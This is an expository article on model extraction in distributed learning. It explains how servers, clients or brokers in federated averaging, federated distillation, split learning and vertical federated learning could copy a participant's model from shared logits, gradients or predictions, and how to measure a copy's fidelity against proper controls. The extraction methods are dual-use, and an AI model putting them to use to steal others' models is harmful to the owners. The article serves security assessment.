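# Copying a Model from Its Outputs in Distributed Learning

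## Distributed learning and how a model is copied from its outputs

In distributed learning, several parties train or run a machine learning model together without handing over their raw data. The parties may be phones, hospitals, banks or rival companies. They keep their data where it is because of privacy law, commercial secrecy or the volume of the data. Instead, they exchange model parameters, predictions, intermediate results or gradients (numbers that indicate how to adjust a model to reduce its error), all of which are computed from the data.

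Whoever receives these signals can also use them to train a second model that behaves like the one that produced them. Researchers call this model extraction. The model under attack is the victim model, and the attacker's imitation of it is the copy. The attacker needs only enough examples of how the victim responds, not its parameters. Distributed learning arrangements differ a good deal in what they send over the network, so the form of these examples depends on the arrangement.

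### One training round in each arrangement

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term federated learning for joint training by many clients under a coordinating server. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters. Client k makes one or more passes of gradient descent over its own nₖ examples and returns its changed parameters wₖ. The server then takes an average, in which clients with more data count for more:

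w ← Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here n is the total number of examples. The server then sends out the new parameters w, and the next round begins. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) say in *The Federation Strikes Back* that a round usually has hundreds to thousands of participants when the clients are phones, and five to ten when they are institutions such as hospitals.

In federated averaging, the server and clients send each other the model itself. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits had 1,663,370 parameters. In every round, each chosen client receives all of them and sends back updated values. These clients have no reason to imitate the shared model, because they already have it.

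Sending parameters creates traffic that grows with the size of the model, and, as *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* points out, a server can only average models that share the same structure and size. Federated distillation avoids both problems by having the clients exchange predictions instead.

The idea goes back to *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2018), though that version differs from the one that matters most for copying. Each device groups its training examples by their true label and averages its model's output probabilities within each group. With ten digits to recognise, this gives ten lists of ten probabilities, or 100 numbers. The server sends each device the average of the other devices' lists, and the device uses it as an additional training target for examples with that label. Each device therefore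 sent and received 100 numbers per round, compared with 1,199,648 each way under parameter averaging. But accuracy was lower with ten devices and unevenly distributed data, where the test device reached 75% under federated distillation and 91% under parameter averaging.

Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, had the clients make predictions on a public dataset, a shared collection of inputs that every party can read. They had businesses and hospitals in mind, each of which wants to design its own model and keep the design to itself. Every client first trains its model on the public dataset (which had labels in this case) and then on its private data. After that, each round has five steps:

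1. Each client computes its model's class scores for the public inputs and sends them to the server.
2. The server averages the scores of all clients, input by input.
3. Each client downloads the average.
4. Each client trains its model to approach the average on the public inputs.
5. Each client trains for a few more passes on its private data.

Li and Wang used 5,000 randomly chosen public inputs per round. In their tests, ten participants with ten different networks gained 20% in accuracy on average compared with not collaborating, and ended a few percent below the accuracy that pooled data would have given. Among later variants, the survey *Federated Learning for Computationally-Constrained Heterogeneous Devices* (2023) lists FedDF, in which the server does the distilling, and FedHe and FedProto, which return to one summary per class and need no public dataset. The public dataset can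 also be unlabelled, as in FedDF, which trains the central model on the client models' outputs for that data.

These designs differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who wants to copy a client's model. A per-class summary comes without any input attached, whereas a FedMD client publishes its model's outputs on inputs that everyone can look up. With ten classes, 5,000 inputs would yield 50,000 numbers per client per round, already matched to their inputs.

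Split learning divides a network between a client, which holds the first layers (the client part), and a server, which holds the rest (the server part). *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and credits it to earlier work by Gupta and Raskar. In each round, the client runs its data through its layers and sends the outputs (activations) of its last layer, called the cut layer, to the server. The server completes the computation, compares the prediction with the correct label, and works backwards through its layers. It returns only the gradient at the cut layer, which the client uses to update its part.

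The client sends h = f(x) for an input x, and the server sends back ∂ℓ/∂h, the rate at which the error ℓ changes with each activation. In the basic version, the client must also give the server the labels. Vepakomma and colleagues proposed a U-shaped variant for cases where the labels are sensitive, such as a patient's diagnosis. In this variant, the last layers run on the client, which computes the error itself, so the server receives neither inputs nor labels. Split learning is attractive mainly because it requires little computation from the client. In a test with 100 clients, each client used 0.15 teraflops of computation under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning.

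Vertical federated learning serves parties that hold different facts about the same people. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the online bank WeBank works with an invoice agency to build risk models for its business customers. One party, the active party, has the labels, such as who defaulted, and the others are passive parties. Before training, the parties match their records with a cryptographic procedure that reveals only the people they have in common. In each round, every party k runs its features through its local model and sends the output, Hₖ, to the active party. The active party combines these outputs into a prediction, computes the error ℓ, and sends each party k the gradient ∂ℓ/∂Hₖ.

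The active party may use a trainable network to combine the partial outputs, which amounts to split learning with several clients, or it may use a fixed function. In either case, the parties continue to exchange partial outputs after training. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that assesses applicants with help from a wearables company and a healthcare centre. The insurer must ask both for new partial outputs for each new applicant, because it cannot compute them itself. In federated averaging, by contrast, a client can make predictions alone.

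### Logits, softmax and temperature

Most of these signals are useful to an imitator for the same reason that they are useful to the collaboration, and the reason lies in how a classifier expresses its output. The last layer of a neural network produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it with an extra setting T, the temperature:

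qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, qᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature. Classifiers normally use T = 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a car and has three classes to choose from, with logits of 4, 2 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 | Bare label |
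|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Truck | 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0 |

The bare label contains only the winning class. The probabilities also show that the network finds this car a good deal more like a truck than like a carrot. Hinton and colleagues argue that such ratios between wrong answers hold much of what a network has learned about how to generalise. [*On the Efficacy*]

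 of *Knowledge Distillation* (2019) puts the point geometrically: if several classes receive high probabilities, the input probably lies close to the boundary between them.

Student A has the same logits as the network above, (4, 2, 0), while student B has (4, 0, 2) and so rates the car closer to a carrot than to a truck. Both students have the same error against the bare label, 0.14, so training on the label does not favour A. Against the network's probabilities at T = 1, the error is 0.44 for A and 0.64 for B, so training on this one answer from the network pushes B towards the right ordering.

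### The distillation loss

Training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher) is knowledge distillation. Hinton and colleagues built on earlier work by Caruana and his collaborators, and their purpose was benign: they wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one cheap enough to deploy. The student minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

L = λ T² H(p, q) + (1 − λ) H(y, q′)

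The teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T are p and q, q′ is the student's output at temperature 1, and y is the correct label. H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ, which is smallest when b equals a. It is also the error used to compare students A and B. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft targets, which shrink roughly as 1/T² as the temperature rises. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the label term, and a student can be trained without that term when there are no labels.

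At a high temperature T, if each model's logits average zero for every input, the gradient of the first term for class i is close to (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²), where zᵢ is the student's logit, vᵢ the teacher's, and N the number of classes. Minimizing this term then moves the student's logits toward the teacher's. FedMD clients send logits without applying softmax, and a recipient can match these directly or convert them to probabilities at any temperature. Sending exact probabilities instead changes little, because their logarithms equal the logits up to one constant per input.

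A student can learn much more from soft targets than from ordinary labels. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recognition model with 85 million parameters on only 3% of the data. With ordinary labels, it classified 44.5% of the test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. With soft targets from a model trained on all the data, it classified 57.0% correctly, compared with 58.9% when trained on all the data with ordinary labels.

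In another test, the experimenters removed every image of the digit 3 from the student's training data. The student missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but after the experimenters raised its bias for that class, it recognised 98.6% of them. The teacher's scores for images of other digits had evidently conveyed much of what a 3 looks like.

These results overstate what an attacker can usually do. The students in both experiments trained on data from the teacher's training set, and the experimenters chose the correction for the missing digit by its effect on the test set. Someone copying a competitor's model will usually have neither advantage.

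### From distillation to extraction

Model extraction is distillation without the consent of the teacher's owner. In *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who collects pairs of an input x and the victim's output M(x), then chooses the copy that minimises the total discrepancy between its own outputs and the victim's. This is the first term of the distillation loss, with the victim as teacher and the copy as student. The attacker is in a worse position than a legitimate student because it may have to find its own inputs, may see only rounded scores or bare labels, and has a limited query budget (the number of inputs for which it can obtain a response). Some attackers want an accurate model, while others want one that agrees with the victim even where the victim is wrong.

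The study of these attacks began with models offered for queries over the internet. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, drew on older learning theory, including an algorithm by Lowd and Meek for linear classifiers, and applied it to commercial services. Their simplest attack needs no training at all. A logistic regression with d input features returns the probability

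p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

and therefore log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers w and β, so d + 1 random queries are enough, with high probability, to solve for the whole model.

Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on Amazon's and BigML's services, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for victims. They needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to obtain copies that matched the originals on every input tested. With only class labels, they could still match more than 99% of the input space for several types of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as the equation-solving attacks. These results are dated because the victims in those case studies were logistic regressions and decision trees, so the query counts are a poor guide to how many a large neural network would require. The finding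 that copying takes fewer queries when outputs are detailed has held up better, and it agrees with what Hinton and colleagues found about soft targets.

In attacks during joint training, by contrast, the attacker is a participant, often the server or one of the clients. The protocol sends it the victim's signals every round, so it may not have to send any suspicious queries. But the victim model is still being trained, so an answer from an early round comes from a model that has since changed. Split learning and vertical federated learning also give some participants gradients, whereas the services of 2016 returned labels and confidence values.

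The literature on federated systems does not always distinguish model copying from other threats. In its coverage of federated learning, Zhao and colleagues' survey of extraction includes attacks in which servers reconstruct clients' training data and attacks in which clients search the shared model for other participants' private data. A participant can still copy a model from a system that is well protected against these attacks on data.

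## Who sees which outputs, and what there is to steal

Judging how exposed a system is starts with knowing what each party receives. The table shows the usual case for each arrangement. In peer-to-peer exchange, participants send signals directly to their neighbours, without a server. An outside user is a customer who queries a finished model.

| Arrangement | Recipient | Signal received | Can it choose the inputs? | How long it watches | Model it lacks |
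|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Server | Each chosen client's updated parameters | No need | Every round | None |
| Federated averaging | Fellow client | Parameters of the shared model | No need | Each round in which it takes part | Other clients' models before averaging |
| Federated distillation | Server | Each client's logits on the public dataset | In some protocols | Every round | Each client's private model |
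| Federated distillation | Fellow client | Average of the clients' logits | Usually not | Every round | Other clients' private models |
| Peer-to-peer exchange of predictions | Neighbour | Each neighbour's own predictions | Depends on who sets the shared inputs | Every round | Neighbours' private models |
| Split learning | Server | Activations at the cut layer, plus labels in the basic version | No | Every training step | Client part |
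| Split learning | Client | Gradients at the cut layer | Yes, it supplies the data | Every training step | Server part |
| Vertical federated learning | Active party | Each passive party's partial outputs | Picks the records, not the partner's data about them | Training and every later prediction | Passive parties' local models |
| Vertical federated learning | Passive party | Gradients for its own partial outputs | Only its own share of each record | Training | Active party's model and those of other passive parties |
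| Federated model offered for queries | Outside user | Labels or scores | Yes, within its query budget | After training | The whole model |

### Inputs, rounds and averages

In federated distillation, the server sees each client's predictions separately, but papers differ on whether it can also choose the inputs. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents AdaMSA, an attack that copies a client's model from its logits, assumes that the server has no control over the public dataset. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) assumes that the server picks public samples for each round, and describes this as a common privilege in such protocols. Both papers assume a semi-honest server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should.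 A server that picks the inputs can choose those it knows least about without breaking any rule, so an assessor should find out who picks them.

In vertical federated learning, the parties must also cooperate on every later prediction. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how a coordinator, often the active party, requests a prediction by sending the others a record's identifier. A bank in this role could decide which customers to ask about, but it could not make up a customer and choose what the partner's files contain.

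A client in federated distillation that downloads only an average sees less than the server, but how much less depends on the number of clients. Let pₖ be client k's logits for one input, and p̄ the plain average over K clients. Client j knows its own logits, so it can compute

(K p̄ − pⱼ) / (K − 1)

A client can subtract its own logits from the shared average to recover the average over the other clients. With two clients, this gives the other client's logits exactly, so averaging hides nothing. With ten, it gives the mean of the other nine clients' logits, but if nine clients pool their logits, they can work out the tenth's. A weighted average makes the subtraction harder if the clients do not know the weights.

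In a peer-to-peer network that exchanges predictions, each neighbour of client k receives pₖ itself, which only the server sees in federated distillation. Removing the server may therefore not help much against model copying, although Zhao and colleagues, in their survey of privacy attacks on federated learning, list the privacy risk of a central server among the limitations of the usual design. A client with four neighbours shows its individual predictions to four parties, and in a consortium of competitors these may be the parties with the most use for a copy. A central server can also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets it see only the sum of the clients' signals, while neighbours who simply send each other their predictions lack this protection.

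### What each party is entitled to

Copying a model is theft only if it gives someone a model that the arrangement was meant to keep from them. Clients in federated averaging cannot steal the shared model, because they already have it. Some consortia put their members' rights in writing. For example, companies in Apheris' *ADMET Network* jointly train models of how the body handles a drug, and they co-own the results. A customer with access only to a model's answers has no such right to the model.

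Participants who share parameters may share only part of a model. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* (Bassani, Brigo and Andrews-Morger, 2023) describes the MELLODDY project, in which ten drug companies trained a neural network by exchanging gradients. According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, the partners trained the trunk of this network together, while each company kept its own head, the part that makes predictions for its own laboratory tests. Each partner was entitled to the trunk but not to the other companies' heads.

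Federated distillation is harder to judge, because the protocol requires participants to learn from each other's predictions. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (2024) describes this transfer of knowledge as the purpose of the aggregated logits. *Dataset Inference* (2021), a paper on resolving model ownership, treats nearly the same procedure as theft, in which the adversary trains on the victim's predictions for unlabelled public data. The difference is that a client training towards p̄ is following the protocol, while a server or neighbour training towards pₖ is copying client k's private model, which nobody agreed to share.

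Such a copy may not be worth having. In *From Private Data to Shared Knowledge*, Hanser, Johnston and colleagues (2023) report a trial with eight pharmaceutical companies on predicting whether a molecule blocks hERG, an ion channel in the heart. Eight private models, one per company, labelled 350,000 public molecules. The researchers combined the labels, kept the 22,000 most confident ones, and trained a student model on them. On an outside benchmark of about 4,500 molecules, the student did better than all eight of its teachers. Removing any single teacher made no substantial difference. A member who had copied one teacher would probably have had a worse model than the student it was entitled to, at least by this benchmark.

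Other results suggest that there is more to steal. Guha and colleagues had 11 companies label about 133,000 public compounds with predictions of how widely each would spread through a rat's body. The student's error on an external test set was about 0.51, while the teachers' errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, so at least one teacher beat the student. Bassani and colleagues at Roche tested models on compounds Roche had measured in 2020 or later. For two of five biological targets, a model trained only on older Roche data did best, ahead of every model that used other companies' predictions. For two more, the best model combined shared predictions with Roche's own data. A private model seems to be most valuable for the kind of chemistry its owner works on. A competitor moving into the same area would have reason to want that model even if it already had the consensus.

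In split learning and vertical federated learning, the parties never share the complete model, so each has only its own piece. A copy of another party's piece is not always useful by itself. A bank that copied an online retailer's local model would still need the retailer's purchase records to run it. The bank could instead train a model to predict the retailer's partial outputs from its own data, but this would work only to the extent that the two datasets contain overlapping information. A passive party that copied the active party's model would have something closer to a finished product, because that model produces the prediction. If the active party combines the partial outputs with a fixed function, however, it has no trained combining network to copy.

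Some owners make their models public. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (Rodríguez-Belenguer, Amberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how BASF, Merck Healthcare, Novartis and Sanofi each trained a model to predict the result of the Ames test, which uses bacteria to find out whether a substance causes mutations. They uploaded all four models to a public repository, where anyone can download the coefficients. The companies protected only the chemical structures in their training data, and they replaced company names with letters when reporting each model's performance. These firms are willing to cooperate on drug safety, but they might well be less willing to share a model that picks drug candidates.

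### The case for sending outputs, and the reply

Designers of prediction-sharing protocols hold that a client discloses less by sending outputs than by sending its whole model. Wan and colleagues criticise this view but grant its appeal, calling the practice a form of data minimisation. Their comparison with earlier work partly supports the designers. It lists five attacks on federated learning that infer something about clients' data. All five need the model and its gradients, and none applies when clients share only logits.

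The designers are also right in the stricter sense that outputs usually reveal less than parameters. Anyone with the parameters can compute the model's output for any input, whereas outputs on a limited set of inputs are generally consistent with many possible models. But for simple models, outputs can be enough to recover the model completely, as Tramèr and colleagues' attack on logistic regression showed. Large networks are harder to recover, though an attacker who wants a working substitute does not need the original parameters.

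Wan and colleagues argue that a server can approximate the behavior of a client's model from its logits alone, without knowing the architecture or the distribution of the private data. They report that the risk remains even when the public data is unrelated to the private data. They also argue that hiding the model helps protect its training data, because an attacker with a good copy can use it in attacks that reconstruct training examples or test whether a particular record was among them. If so, a protocol that fails to protect the model also weakens the protection of the data, which was the reason for keeping everything local.

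Other critics focus on the risk to private data. *A Survey on Privacy Vulnerabilities through Logit Inversion in Distillation-based Federated Learning*, by Yun, Cho and Paek, reviews attacks that reconstruct private images from public predictions. One of these uses the difference in confidence between a client's model, which has seen the private data, and the server's, which has seen only public data. Such attacks show that predictions can reveal more than designers expected, but they do not measure how well anyone can copy a model. Sending outputs is still safer than sending parameters, but whether a client's model is safe depends on how many outputs the client sends, in what detail, and on which inputs.

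### Drug companies that share predictions

The best-described working systems come from drug research. Lhasa Limited, a not-for-profit organisation in Leeds, developed a method called FLuID (Federated Learning Using Information Distillation) and a platform called Effiris. *Data-driven federated learning in drug discovery with knowledge distillation* (Sabnis and Delaunois, 2025) describes the method from the point of view of UCB, one of the companies involved. Each company trains a model on its own data and uses it to annotate a shared public dataset. The annotations are then combined for all to use.

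The resemblance to federated distillation is close, with Lhasa in the server's place. Lhasa Limited's *Using privacy-preserving federated learning to enable pre-competitive cross-industry knowledge sharing* (2023) calls this role that of an "honest broker". Bassani and colleagues give the most detail about who receives what, based on a trial in which seven companies used Effiris:

- Lhasa receives each company's predictions on more than 300,000 public molecules, which Lhasa itself selected. It has no access to the company's model or training data.
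- Members receive combined predictions. Effiris trains on 20,000 of them, ideally half active and half inactive, but Roche was also able to train its own models on the full set.

Lhasa therefore chooses the inputs and sees each company's answers separately, although the published procedure has only one exchange for each target. Members are in a weaker position because, if all seven companies contributed to a label, a member that managed to remove its own share would still have only a blend of the other six models' predictions. In the earlier trial with eight companies, Hanser and colleagues also weighted the blend, giving a prediction more weight the closer the molecule was to that company's training data.

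Whoever computes the weighted average needs these weights, which reflect how close each public molecule is to each company's data. Several hundred thousand of them could give a rough map of the chemistry a company has worked on. Bassani and colleagues acknowledge a small risk that the scores accompanying predictions leak information, even though the scores contain no chemical structures.

The participants make strong claims about privacy. Sabnis and Delaunois write that the process "ensures complete privacy", and Lhasa Limited's *Advancing drug discovery though data-driven federated learning* describes the original private labels as anonymous and untraceable. Bassani and colleagues are more careful. They consider the risk small because neither Lhasa nor the users can access the private models, users cannot trace the combined predictions back to a company, and anything traced back would concern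 only public compounds.

The last of these reasons is a good answer to the fear that a competitor might learn a secret structure, but it doesn't address copying. A large set of public compounds with one company's predictions attached is what an attacker needs to train a copy. The second reason protects a company from other members but not from Lhasa, which has to receive the individual predictions to combine them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Lhasa has misused the predictions, but a company that joins is relying on Lhasa's honesty, because the method itself doesn't rule out a copy.

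The Effiris partners' own tests give a rough idea of how good such a copy might be, because the partners trained students only on combined predictions, for eight biological targets. Lhasa Limited measured the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Six students scored between 0.21 and 0.56, above the partners' minimum of 0.2 for a successful transfer. The other two scored 0.06 and 0.19, which Lhasa attributed mainly to a strong bias in the companies' original data. For most targets, the students thus learned a useful part of the companies' knowledge from predictions alone, though far from all of it. These scores measure performance on a test set, not agreement with any one teacher, so they do not show how closely a student could imitate a single company's model.

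The choice of public molecules may limit the exposure further. When Bassani and colleagues plotted the molecules by their chemical features, the 20,000 used for training did not overlap strongly with Roche's own compounds. Training a copy on them would reveal little about how Roche's model behaves on compounds like Roche's own, where it is probably most valuable. Bassani and colleagues recommend better coverage to improve accuracy, but this would also make the predictions more useful to someone copying a model.

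Hospitals have tried the same approach with a different aim. In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, teacher models trained on patients' records label public data, and a student model learns from these labels. The developers intend from the start to share the student with other health systems without exposing the records, but they still need to protect the teachers.

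Neither Lhasa's accounts of FLuID and Effiris nor UCB's mention anyone copying a participant's model. This is weak evidence of safety, because a broker or neighbour can train a copy offline from predictions it has already received, and the victim would see no sign of it. The evidence that copying works comes from experiments. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, and Wan and colleagues tested their attack in settings they had designed. Such experiments can show that a party in a given position could build a copy, but not how often anyone has done so.

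## How to tell whether a copy is a good one

A copy can match its victim in one respect and fall well short in another. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates three goals that attackers may have: accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence. Many later papers also report KL divergence, which compares the two models' output probabilities.

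### What the measures capture

Let M(x) be the class that the victim picks for input x, and C(x) the class that the copy picks. On N test inputs with correct labels yᵢ,

Accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(xᵢ) = M(xᵢ)]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Measuring fidelity requires the victim's answers but no correct labels. The two goals conflict whenever the victim makes mistakes, because a copy that corrects a mistake gains accuracy and loses fidelity. Knowing both models' accuracy also says little about how often they agree. If the victim's accuracy is a and the copy's is c, fidelity can lie anywhere between a + c − 1 and 1 − |a − c|, so two models that are each right 75% of the time may agree on as few as 50% of inputs or on all of them.

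Functional equivalence means that the copy gives the same output as the victim for every possible input, including inputs that never occur in practice. The two models can still have different parameters. In many networks, doubling the weights and bias going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves every output unchanged. Testing a sample of inputs cannot establish functional equivalence, and Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking it is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for someone who has both models' weights.

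Attacks that aim for equivalence therefore tend to calculate the weights instead of training a copy. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) describes a method from 2020 that first finds the absolute values of a layer's weights and then their signs. A trained copy is usually far from equivalent. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using the victim's exact training set. Fidelity on ordinary test images was 93.4%, and it rose only to 93.7% when they also fixed the random starting weights and the order of the training data. On images altered to fool the victim it was 67.1%, and on random noise 60.2%. A fidelity figure therefore applies only to inputs like those in the test.

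KL divergence measures how far the copy's probabilities q are from the victim's probabilities p for one input:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero only if the two lists of probabilities are identical, and testers usually average it over the test inputs. It equals the cross-entropy H(p, q) minus H(p, p). The copy cannot affect H(p, p), so training it to minimise cross-entropy with the victim's probabilities also minimises KL divergence. In the earlier example of the car photograph, student A has a KL divergence of 0 from the network, and student B, which rates the car closer to a carrot than to a truck, has 0.20. Both have perfect fidelity on that photograph because both answer "car".

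Which measure matters depends on what the attacker wants. A company that wants a working product without paying to develop it needs accuracy, and doesn't need the copy to reproduce the victim's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this kind of theft with reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare a further attack on the victim. An attacker looking for inputs that the victim will misclassify needs fidelity. Someone testing whether a particular record was in the training data also needs fidelity, and benefits if the copy reproduces the victim's confidence as well. Functional equivalence would let an attacker inspect what the victim's internal layers have learned. In split learning, the victim may be only part of a network, in which case the tester must join the copy to layers that turn activations into classes before measuring accuracy or fidelity.

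### Controls

None of these measures shows how much the attacker gained from the victim. For that, a tester needs to know how well the attacker would have done without the victim's answers. The most direct way to find out is to train a second model on the attacker's own data alone.

Jagielski and colleagues ran such a control. Their victim was trained on 1 billion private Instagram images, and their attacker had the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. A copy trained on the victim's answers reached 94.64% fidelity, on a looser measure that uses each model's five top-ranked classes. The same network trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels reached 93.93%. Access to the victim thus added 0.71 percentage points of agreement. With a tenth of the photographs, it added 1.23 points.

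This control needs labels, which the attacker may not have, but it may not need many. Jagielski and colleagues obtained a copy with 87.98% accuracy using the victim's labels for only 250 CIFAR-10 images (small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes). They used MixMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. Ordinary training on 250 labels gave 53.35%. Anyone can label 250 such photographs by hand, so a fair control for a task like this should have both the labels and MixMatch. A weaker control may be realistic for medical scans, which need a specialist to label them.

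In federated distillation, clients may train on the averaged predictions anyway, so if a server copies client k's model, the tester should compare the copy with a student trained on the average for the same public inputs. Suppose the student agrees with client k's model on 9,000 of 10,000 test inputs, and the copy agrees on 9,200. The copy's fidelity is 92%, but seeing client k's predictions separately has gained the server agreement on only 200 more inputs. The tester can learn more from the 1,000 inputs on which the student and client k disagree, because any private knowledge that the average lost must appear there, along with client k's private mistakes. The tester should compare accuracy in the same way, because the student may be more accurate than the copied model, as it was in the hERG trial.

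Finally, the tester should measure the chosen copy on a test set not used to choose it. Attackers often train many copies, or save one copy at many stages, and the highest score is partly luck. On 10,000 test inputs, a score near 73% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. If 20 equally good copies made independent errors, the highest scorer would look about 0.8 points better than it is, or nearly 4 points better on a test set of 500 patient records. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that this error is smaller when the candidates make similar predictions, as copies of one victim probably do. It can still exceed a gain as small as 0.71 points. In their MixMatch tests, Jagielski and colleagues reported the median of the last 20 saved versions instead of picking the best one.

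### Copying a federated image classifier

Ahamed, Roy and colleagues (2025) provide a useful case for applying these controls in *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*. They trained image classifiers by federated averaging with 5 or 10 clients, then attacked the finished models as an outside user would. They gave half of each dataset's training images to the clients to train the victim model and used the other half as the attacker's queries. The attacker recorded the victim's prediction for each image and trained a copy on the resulting image-prediction pairs.

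The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients for a basic convolutional neural network (CNN) and a ResNet, which is a deeper network. Each cell shows the copy's accuracy, then its fidelity, in percent.

| Queries | CNN, from scratch | ResNet, from scratch | ResNet, pre-trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 53.13 / 56.38 | 52.12 / 52.82 | 66.88 / 68.98 |
| 10,000 | 63.83 / 65.23 | 59.19 / 58.82 | 69.70 / 69.94 |
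| 20,000 | 70.05 / 70.16 | 66.03 / 66.64 | 73.65 / 73.45 |
| 25,000 | 73.05 / 73.40 | 68.94 / 68.38 | 76.12 / 74.16 |
| Victim's accuracy | 76.57 | 82.39 | 82.39 |

With 25,000 queries, the CNN copy came within 3.5 points of its victim's accuracy. Federated training made little difference, as copies of the CNN reached 73.7% when the victim was trained centrally, 71.86% when it was trained with five clients and 73.05% with ten. The study is therefore best read as ordinary query-based extraction from a model that happened to be trained federatedly. It does not show what a participant could learn from the signals exchanged during training.

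The KL figures are harder to use. They are about 0.02 for the CNN copy with 25,000 queries and 0.0003 for the ResNet copy trained from scratch, even though the ResNet copy agreed with its victim less often. The gap may come from how the outputs were scaled or averaged, so it seems safer to compare KL figures only within one type of network.

The fidelity of 73.40% looks like good evidence of copying at first. If the victim's and the CNN copy's errors were independent, and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the two would agree on

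0.7657 × 0.7305 + (0.2343 × 0.2695) / 9 ≈ 0.57

or about 57% of the test images. The measured figure is almost 17 points higher. But independence is a poor baseline, because some images are harder than others for almost any model.

Two networks can agree on most images without either having copied the other. Suppose 70% of images are easy and any competent network gets them right 95% of the time, while the other 30% are hard and networks get them right 30% of the time. Each network's accuracy is then 75.5%. Two networks that have never been in contact will both be right on about 66% of images and both wrong on about 15%. When both are wrong, they will often make the same mistake, because a blurry cat, for example, looks more like a dog than a ship. If they make the same mistake half of the time, they agree on about 73% of all images.

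Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that, for every pair of ImageNet models tested, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of images. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), even networks trained on labels from different human annotators tended to make similar judgments.

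The closest match to Ahamed and colleagues' set-up is in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021). Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, and neither network saw the other's outputs. The two networks typically disagreed on a share of test images equal to 1 to 1.1 times their error rate. Ahamed and colleagues' victim and CNN copy had error rates of 23.4% and 27.0%, and they disagreed on 26.6% of the test images. Two unconnected networks with these error rates might well have disagreed about as often. This is a rough estimate, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs shared a training procedure and fitted their training data almost perfectly, while the copy learned from another model's predictions.

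Determining how much of the agreement came from the victim requires an independently trained control, which here would be the same CNN trained on the attacker's 25,000 images with CIFAR-10's own labels. Ahamed and colleagues report no such control, but their centrally trained victim is close to one, since it is a basic CNN trained on the other 25,000 images. It scored 80.19%, so an attacker with correct labels for its own half would probably have scored higher by training on them than the copy did. An attacker with unlabelled images would have gained 25,000 labels, which could be worth a good deal of money but are not evidence that the copy captured anything peculiar to the victim.

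The attacker also benefited from drawing its queries from the other half of the victim's dataset, which supplied images of the same kind, collected and labelled by the same people. An outside customer would often have to use less suitable images, although a hospital attacking a consortium of similar hospitals might not.

The same study included MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 5,000 queries, a CNN copy reached 98.68% accuracy, compared with 99.39% for the ten-client victim. This shows even less about copying, because any two competent digit classifiers agree on nearly every image.

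### Pre-trained copies

For the copies in the last column of the table, Ahamed and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet already trained on other images, using the victim's outputs. Compared with starting from random weights, this raised accuracy from 52.12% to 66.88% with 5,000 queries. With 25,000 queries, it raised accuracy by 7.2 points and fidelity by 5.8.

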